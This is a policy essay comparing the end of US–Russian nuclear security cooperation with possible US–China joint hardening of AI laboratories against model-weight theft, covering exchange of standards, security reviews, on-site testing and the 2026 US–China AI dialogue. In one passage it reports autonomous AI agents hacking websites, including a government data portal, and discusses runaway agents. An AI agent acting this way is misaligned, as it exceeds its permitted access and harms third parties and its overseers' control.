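About 40 officials and specialists from the two countries met in Moscow and, on 16 December, signed a three-page declaration that ended most of the work from New Year's Day. Bellona (2015), relaying the Boston Globe, listed what stopped: security upgrades in some of the seven closed cities that held Russia's largest stocks of uranium and plutonium, joint security work at 18 civilian sites, planned surveillance systems for 13 buildings, and radiation detectors for Russian borders, airports and ports. David Huizenga, who led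 the American delegation, took some comfort from the Russians' repeated statements that they intended to finish the work themselves.

### Why it ended

Russia refused to extend the umbrella agreement 17 months before it annexed Crimea, so the quarrel over Ukraine cannot explain the first part of the break. But in 2013 Russia chose to keep the work on nuclear material, and it ended most of that work only after the quarrel. The United States had stopped the parts of the relationship that Russia valued, such as nuclear energy and research, and expected Russia to continue the part that Americans valued. Roth thought it unsurprising that Russia responded by stopping that part. The American programme was already due to hand everything over to Russia by January 2018, so the quarrel probably brought the end forward by about three years.

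Intelligence fears partly explain why the Defence Ministry left in 2013. They explain less of what happened in 2014, because by then an agreement let Russia keep Americans out of any restricted building and still receive American money. Roth writes that the FSB disliked the amount of access, and that Russia tolerated it less as it needed the help less. But he quotes no FSB officer, and in its public statements in 2012 Russia put more weight on unequal treatment.

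The evidence for national pride is better. In the same weeks of 2012, Russia closed the office of USAID, the American development agency, and told the UN children's agency, which posed no risk to nuclear secrets, to finish its programmes by the end of the year. The ministry gave the same reason in both cases, that Russia should no longer receive aid. Ryabkov denied that the nuclear decision was connected to those closures, and said the government had already considered leaving in 2006. Buzhinsky confirms this, and adds that officials in Rosatom and two ministries had not wanted to lose a mechanism that worked, but he thought Russia had to leave in 2013 "if only for considerations of prestige".

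Russia could afford the refusal because its finances had recovered, but the recovery alone does not explain it. Buzhinsky estimated that replacing the American money would cost $300–400 million a year for several years. Russia was already much richer in 2006, when it extended the agreement, and its economy was getting worse in late 2014, when it gave up the remaining money.

Kovchegin gave another reason, largely unrelated to spying or pride, for stopping the work at individual sites. American money was by then paying to replace equipment that Americans had supplied in the 1990s, and Russian managers were leaving the security of their own sites to foreigners. He thought they would take more responsibility once the money stopped. He also wrote that Russia still needed to get much better at maintaining the systems, although two of his colleagues wrote in the study's opening chapter that all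 the objectives had been achieved.

The two sides later blamed each other. Oswald (2015) interviewed people in both capitals for *Chill With Russia Brings Nuclear Insecurity*. Rose Gottemoeller, by then a senior State Department official, said that Washington was willing to resume cooperation and that Moscow was delaying. Anton Khlopkov, who directed a research centre in Moscow, found it "humiliating" that Americans still doubted Russia's commitment to nuclear security. Nikolai Ponomarev-Stepnoi, a former vice president of the Kurchatov Institute, thought both governments had been looking for disagreements to justify the break, and described communication between them as "not even at zero but negative".

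### What Americans could still find out

In February 2020 GAO published a review of what the Energy Department had achieved at the 25 nuclear material sites still in the programme in 2010. Many of the planned upgrades were complete, and people who had worked on them said security had improved significantly. One team estimated it had finished 90 per cent of its projects, but work at other sites was further behind. At one, the Americans left before workers had finished installing several kilometres of fence, guard towers and sensors, and the team could not find out whether the site ever completed the work. At another, the department had set aside $1 million to move the guards closer to the material and $300,000 for new alarm software, but Russia ended the cooperation before signing either contract.

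The American teams had also rated each site on its ability to maintain its systems without help. Between GAO's 2010 review and the last assessments, mostly made from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half. These ratings are the best evidence that the sites could manage alone, but the teams made them while the United States was still paying for part of the work.

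The auditors had very little information about the years after 2014. Russia refused to let them interview its officials, and the CIA did not provide the threat information they had requested. Six experts from outside government, judging from past habits rather than recent visits, told them that sites had probably maintained their defences against outside attackers but were probably not doing enough to prevent theft by employees. One expert said the Russian security services had tightened their control of the closed cities, which might have reduced the risk of insider theft for now. He feared that sites would come to rely on guards and neglect their accounting for nuclear material. The Soviet system had the same weakness, as the Podolsk theft showed.

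After the break, the Energy Department continued to work with Rostekhnadzor, the Russian civilian nuclear regulator, and gave technical support for 11 regulations, including rules on assessing vulnerabilities and moving material. None of the people the auditors interviewed could say how well sites followed the rules, and they believed that fines were negligible. Since fiscal year 2015, Congress had barred the department from paying for most new nuclear security work in Russia unless the energy secretary issued a waiver. Congress tightened the waiver's terms in the law for fiscal year 2017, and no secretary had used one by the time of the review. Russia would discuss nuclear security only together with nuclear energy, safety and science.

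The two countries also still co-chaired the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a partnership of 88 states. It suspended its meetings after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia has since left the plutonium disposal agreement. Americans last made detailed observations inside most of the Russian sites about twelve years ago.

### Accusations about biological laboratories

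Biological work was already the most distrusted part of the relationship before 2013. Buzhinsky complained that the Americans suspected Russia of developing biological weapons and wanted to inspect its laboratories, but would not allow inspections of their own. He thought including biological work would only have made the 2013 agreement harder to reach.

The Pentagon continued its biological programme in other former Soviet countries, where it paid for laboratories that detect outbreaks and store dangerous microbes safely. In October 2018 the Russian Defence Ministry, citing documents released by a former Georgian security minister, claimed that one of them, the Lugar Center in Tbilisi, was a cover for work on biological weapons. Georgia and the United States denied the claim. That November, foreign experts toured the centre at Georgia's invitation and reported nothing inconsistent with peaceful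 purposes. A short tour could not rule out hidden work, but it was stronger evidence than Russia's documents, which came from a political opponent of the Georgian government.

Russia made similar claims about Ukraine after invading it in February 2022. Its documents showed that the Pentagon had paid for Ukrainian laboratories that kept samples of dangerous diseases, which neither the US nor Ukraine had hidden. Public health laboratories need such samples to identify outbreaks, so their presence did not show that anyone was making weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told the Security Council in March 2022 that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. She added that it had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate, because the treaty banning these weapons has no inspectorate.

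Russia took its complaint to a formal meeting of the treaty's members in Geneva that September, but the meeting ended without agreement. In November Russia asked the Security Council to set up a commission to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

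## What joint hardening of AI labs would show a rival

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would agree on best practices for AI so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). American engineers had gone to Russia for much the same reason, to protect something dangerous from theft. But an agreement on best practices could mean swapping a few documents, or it could mean American engineers testing the defences of a Chinese data centre. How much each side learned about the other would depend on which it was.

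### Who proposes it, and in what form

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a national strategy with three parts. The first is keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, because they fear that AI systems skilled at hacking or virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. The second is competition, in which each state uses AI to strengthen its economy and army. The third is deterrence, in which a state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its project.

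The first and third parts conflict. A state that means to sabotage a rival's laboratory needs some way into it, and defences that keep terrorists out may also keep saboteurs out, depending on how good they are. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, sorts laboratory security into five levels by the attackers it should stop. The third level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while the fifth should stop the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority. Two rivals could help each other reach the third level and still be able to break into each other's laboratories, which might make their intelligence services less opposed to the idea. But the levels overlap, because letting fewer people handle a laboratory's weights makes them harder for foreign spies to steal as well as for gangs.

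A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would go much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and check compliance by tracking AI chips and verifying their use. Inspectors would look for forbidden training rather than poor security, but they would probably have to enter some of the same buildings. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

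RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) offers the most cautious version. Its precedent is Cold War cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States was safer if Soviet weapons were under firm control, and it might be safer if Chinese AI were too. But advice that makes Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable, so on this view it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management and incident reporting.

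### The US–China dialogue of autumn 2026

The dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026 is close to that cautious version. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that just before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Bessent was proposing an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The White House and the Chinese State Council then published almost identical sentences, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They set up a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due in November. The White House used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of AI. Neither sentence mentions theft or non-state actors, Bessent's subject in May.

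The two sides also described the purpose differently. In May, AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* quoted Bessent as saying that Washington would "put in US best practices, US values on this" and then take them to the world. He also did not think there would be any talks if China were ahead. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman spoke of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

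Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of the US–Chinese AI dialogue in September. Officials prepared the second round within the two countries' trade talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網). In October Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out possible subjects for it in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides could agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control over a model, and on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to.

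On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert.

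Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the second round of the US–China AI dialogue. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (24 November 2026) still described that round as upcoming. The presidents expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

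The important gap for joint hardening is in the meaning of "incident". Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in written comments to AFP whether the word would cover a stolen model. Either government would have reason to hesitate before reporting a theft, because doing so would mean admitting a break-in and telling the rival that criminals had a copy, which they might sell or guard badly. The rival might then try to get the copy.

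Reporting an AI agent that has got out of control reveals less to a rival than joint hardening would. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought a hotline could help in such cases, but that it was unclear how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that an intrusion by runaway agents was not a deliberate attack. The FSB had the same difficulty believing American visitors' assurances.

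The talks went ahead despite distrust on both sides. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Jensen Huang had also just resigned as head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, after a report that he had had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation a smear, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company or national secrets had leaked. A spy scandal had ended the American laboratories' exchange with China in 1999, but this one did not come up when the presidents met, Bessent said. The officials in these talks, however,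 do not enter each other's laboratories, so they gave investigators less to worry about than the physicists of the 1990s had.

### Exchanging standards

The least intrusive way to help a rival is to describe good security. For model weights, much of this advice is already public. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems, cutting the number of people with access, screening for disloyal employees and hiring outsiders to test the defences. The American company Anthropic announced further measures in May 2025: two people must approve some kinds of access to its weights, and the company limits how much data can leave the machines that hold them. It aimed these protections mainly at criminals, terrorists and corporate spies.

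A rival learns almost nothing about a particular laboratory from a list like this, because it is public. Governments might add advice based on their own classified experience, which would reveal more. If a government suddenly urges everyone to replace a certain kind of device, a rival may guess that the government has seen someone break in through one, or has done so itself. Incident reports carry a similar risk, since the date of a report shows how long the victim took to notice the break-in.

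Standards show only what a laboratory ought to do. American auditors in Russia found good metal detectors that the guards ignored, and a written standard would not have revealed that.

### Reviewing a laboratory's defences

A reviewer compares the standard with what the laboratory does. She reads its security plans, interviews its staff and studies the results of earlier tests, perhaps without entering the building. To judge how well the weights are protected, she has to know which machines hold them, who can use those machines, which suppliers the laboratory depends on and how quickly somebody responds to an alarm. An American engineer learned similar things about vaults from a vulnerability assessment in Russia.

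A reviewer who checks a laboratory's limit on outgoing data can't avoid learning sensitive facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's weights take up one terabyte and the laboratory lets only one gigabyte a day leave the machines that hold them. Copying the whole model out would take about a thousand days, which gives the laboratory plenty of time to notice. But if engineers can raise the limit to a hundred gigabytes a day for urgent work, the same copy takes ten days. The reviewer has to ask about such exceptions to judge how well the limit protects the weights, and a foreign intelligence service would want to know about them too.

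Some substitutes would tell her less. A tester from the laboratory's own country could do the review and pass on a certificate, like the assurances that Russian plants offered in place of visits. Or the two sides could agree on a threshold beforehand and let the reviewer learn only whether the laboratory meets it, as the information barrier designed for Mayak would have done for plutonium. In both cases she would have to trust whoever produced the answer. Software settings are also easier to reverse than the fences that contractors built in Siberia, because engineers can change a setting back an hour after the test.

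### Installing or testing equipment on site

The third kind of help would put the rival's engineers or equipment inside the laboratory. The engineers might install devices that control access to the weights, or test the defences by trying to break in with the owner's permission. A live test is the best evidence that a system works, but it also shows the testers what failed and how the staff behave during an attack.

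Equipment exposes its recipient to spying for longer than a visit does, because it stays after the engineers leave and usually needs software updates from its maker. Each update gives the maker's government another chance to add a backdoor. Such fears already affect ordinary trade. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what it called security risks from backdoors in the H20, a chip the company sold to Chinese customers. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. An FSB source had voiced the same suspicion about the fencing that the Pentagon sent for warhead stores, but a fence sensor is much easier to take apart than a modern chip.

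The helper is exposed as well. Once the rival has its equipment, the rival's engineers can study it for as long as they like. If the helper's own laboratories use the same product, the engineers will learn how those laboratories protect themselves. A government could avoid this by sending an older or simpler product, but that would give weaker protection.

### Which safety work rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) covers AI safety research more broadly. Bucknall and colleagues point out that American and Chinese researchers already cooperate on AI, and that the danger depends on the subject. They warn that joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the partner an opportunity to do harm. They assess these risks for methods of verifying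 claims about AI systems, shared protocols, shared infrastructure, and evaluations of what models can do.

Verification methods and shared protocols were found to be more suitable areas for cooperation. Evaluations are harder to share when they test whether a model could help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because a good test contains information that governments keep secret. This matters for Bessent's plan to exchange practices for testing models before release. Two governments could compare how they organise such tests without much risk, but handing over test questions about biological weapons would show a rival what a state's experts think matters.

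Protecting weights from theft was not one of the four areas, but the same four risks can be applied to it:

| Risk | Exchanging standards | Reviewing defences | Equipment or tests on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances dangerous AI everywhere | hardly | hardly | hardly |
| Helps the rival's AI catch up | hardly | somewhat, if reviewers see how the laboratory trains models | more, since visitors talk to engineers |
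| Exposes sensitive information | a little | where the weights are and who can reach them | also which defences fail and how staff react |
| Gives the partner a chance to do harm | hardly | knowledge of weak points | weak points, and its own devices inside |

Joint hardening does well on the first risk, the one that worries many AI safety researchers most, because better security does not make a model more capable. It does badly on the last two, which are the ones counterintelligence officers care about. RAND's advice to keep to procedures and incident reports fits the first column.

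In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the trust needed to share nuclear safety and security technology depends on how complex the technology is. An engineer can explain the idea of a simple coded lock to a rival in a few sentences, and the rival can build its own. A complicated system takes practical knowledge that people pass on by working together, so sharing it depends on scientists who have come to trust one another. If he is right, the first kind of help with AI security needs little trust and the third kind needs a lot. Not all AI security is complicated, however. Commercial firms sell much of it around the world, and Chinese engineers can learn to encrypt a file without American visitors.

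RAND likewise concludes from the case of the nuclear locks that early contact between specialists can make later cooperation possible. The United States and China have little such contact, even in nuclear security. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has "derailed official engagement" in that field, ten years after the two countries opened a joint training centre outside Beijing. Experts still met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

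### When the thing to protect is information

The United States had more plutonium than it needed, so nobody thought American visitors to Mayak had come to steal Russia's. They could be suspected only of collecting facts about it. Visitors to an AI lab could be suspected of trying to steal the model weights, because the weights are information that a rival state might want as much as any criminal does. The people offering to guard them would work for a government that could use them.

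The risk of theft is lower if the visitors come from the country that is ahead. American engineers reviewing a weaker Chinese model would have little reason to steal it, though they would like to know how far behind it was. Chinese engineers in a leading American laboratory would have more to gain. The leader would therefore risk more from visits on equal terms, but if only Americans made visits, China would see them as similar to the inspections that Russian officials resented.

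Stealing uranium or plutonium removes material, so an inventory can in principle reveal the theft, though none did at Podolsk. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an AI lab must rely on records of who read the file and what left the building. Even if the police catch the thief, the lab cannot be sure of recovering every copy. Prevention therefore matters more for AI labs than it did in Russia, and reviewers have a stronger reason to examine the defences closely.

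Model weights are in other ways easier to protect than nuclear material. Russian uranium and plutonium lay in hundreds of buildings, while a laboratory can keep its best model on a few systems, with some inconvenience to its researchers. Stolen plutonium also stays dangerous for thousands of years, whereas a stolen model loses some of its value when better ones appear. The older model may still be dangerous enough for a terrorist, who doesn't need the best one.

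DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, have published the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. Once weights are public, lab security can't control who gets them. If terrorists could misuse such a model, the useful agreement would be about testing before publication, which is closer to what Bessent and Caixin's contributor want to discuss. The companies still have unreleased models and training methods to protect.

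### Flaws that someone can use from abroad

A spy who noticed a hole in the fence at Sarov could use it only by sending someone there, but people on another continent might be able to exploit a flaw in an AI laboratory's software on the day a reviewer finds it. The laboratory might not know who had done so, because the criminals whom the two governments had agreed to keep out could have found the same flaw. This is the strongest reason to think a security review would be riskier at an AI laboratory than at a nuclear site.

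But software flaws are much quicker to repair than fences. The Russian Defence Ministry took years to install a third of its American fencing. In May 2026 banks and other companies made urgent repairs after Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, exposed serious weaknesses in their software. If the reviewers report everything they find, and the laboratory fixes it within days, the list they take home soon loses most of its value. They could withhold a flaw, though, and the laboratory would have no way of knowing. What they learned about its suppliers, its network and the handful of people allowed to handle the weights would stay useful for longer, because a laboratory can't quickly replace these.

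A state that has a tool such as Mythos can look for weaknesses in a rival's public software without sending anyone, so a visit adds less than it would have ten years ago. But a reviewer who knows which programs a laboratory runs can tell the tool where to search.

Both governments also spy through computer networks. In 2014, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei. Ten years later, American officials said that hackers working for China had entered the networks of several US telephone companies, which China denied. Intelligence services with routes into foreign laboratories would lose some of those routes if joint hardening worked, and would probably tell their own governments so. They might also press for a place on the visiting team.

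A laboratory loses little by admitting a rival's visitors only if their colleagues are already inside its network. If its defences have held, it would be giving away secrets it had so far kept, and no laboratory can be sure whether it has been breached.

### Companies, money and outside testers

Minatom owned the plants it opened or closed, but private companies run the leading American AI laboratories, and their secrets belong to shareholders as well as to the state. Anthropic's engineers could not welcome a Chinese delegation just because the Treasury wanted them to, and the company's lawyers would worry about competitors well before terrorists. A 2017 Chinese law obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so an American host could not treat a Chinese company's engineer as a purely private visitor. Chinese hosts have reason to be equally cautious, since Bessent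 describes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as "very good partners" of his government.

Private ownership could also help. Companies already let other firms audit their security, and know how to write contracts that limit what an auditor may see and keep. Engineers from two companies could compare defences directly, as the Russian and American weapons laboratories did before 1997, without needing both governments to agree on every question. It is doubtful, though, that either government would allow its leading AI companies that much freedom.

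AI companies in both countries can pay for their own security, so neither side needs the other's money. As in the laboratory exchange with China, this would avoid disputes over audits, but no one would lose a contract if the visits stopped. The companies would therefore lack the financial incentive that helped persuade Russian directors to grant access to their sites.

Some AI laboratories are already used to working with outsiders, unlike Russia's weapons plants when the first Americans arrived. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a US government institute access to their new models before release, and a British institute has tested models from several companies. Laboratories that have worked with testers have rules for admitting them, and their staff have learned to answer questions without revealing everything.

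However, these testers mostly study how a model behaves, which they can do remotely by sending it questions. They do not need to know where the weights are, and they come from the company's own country or a close ally. Their experience would help most with the exchange of testing practices that the two governments have planned. It would help less with a rival's review of a company's defences, because the company would have to reveal what it normally hides from outsiders.
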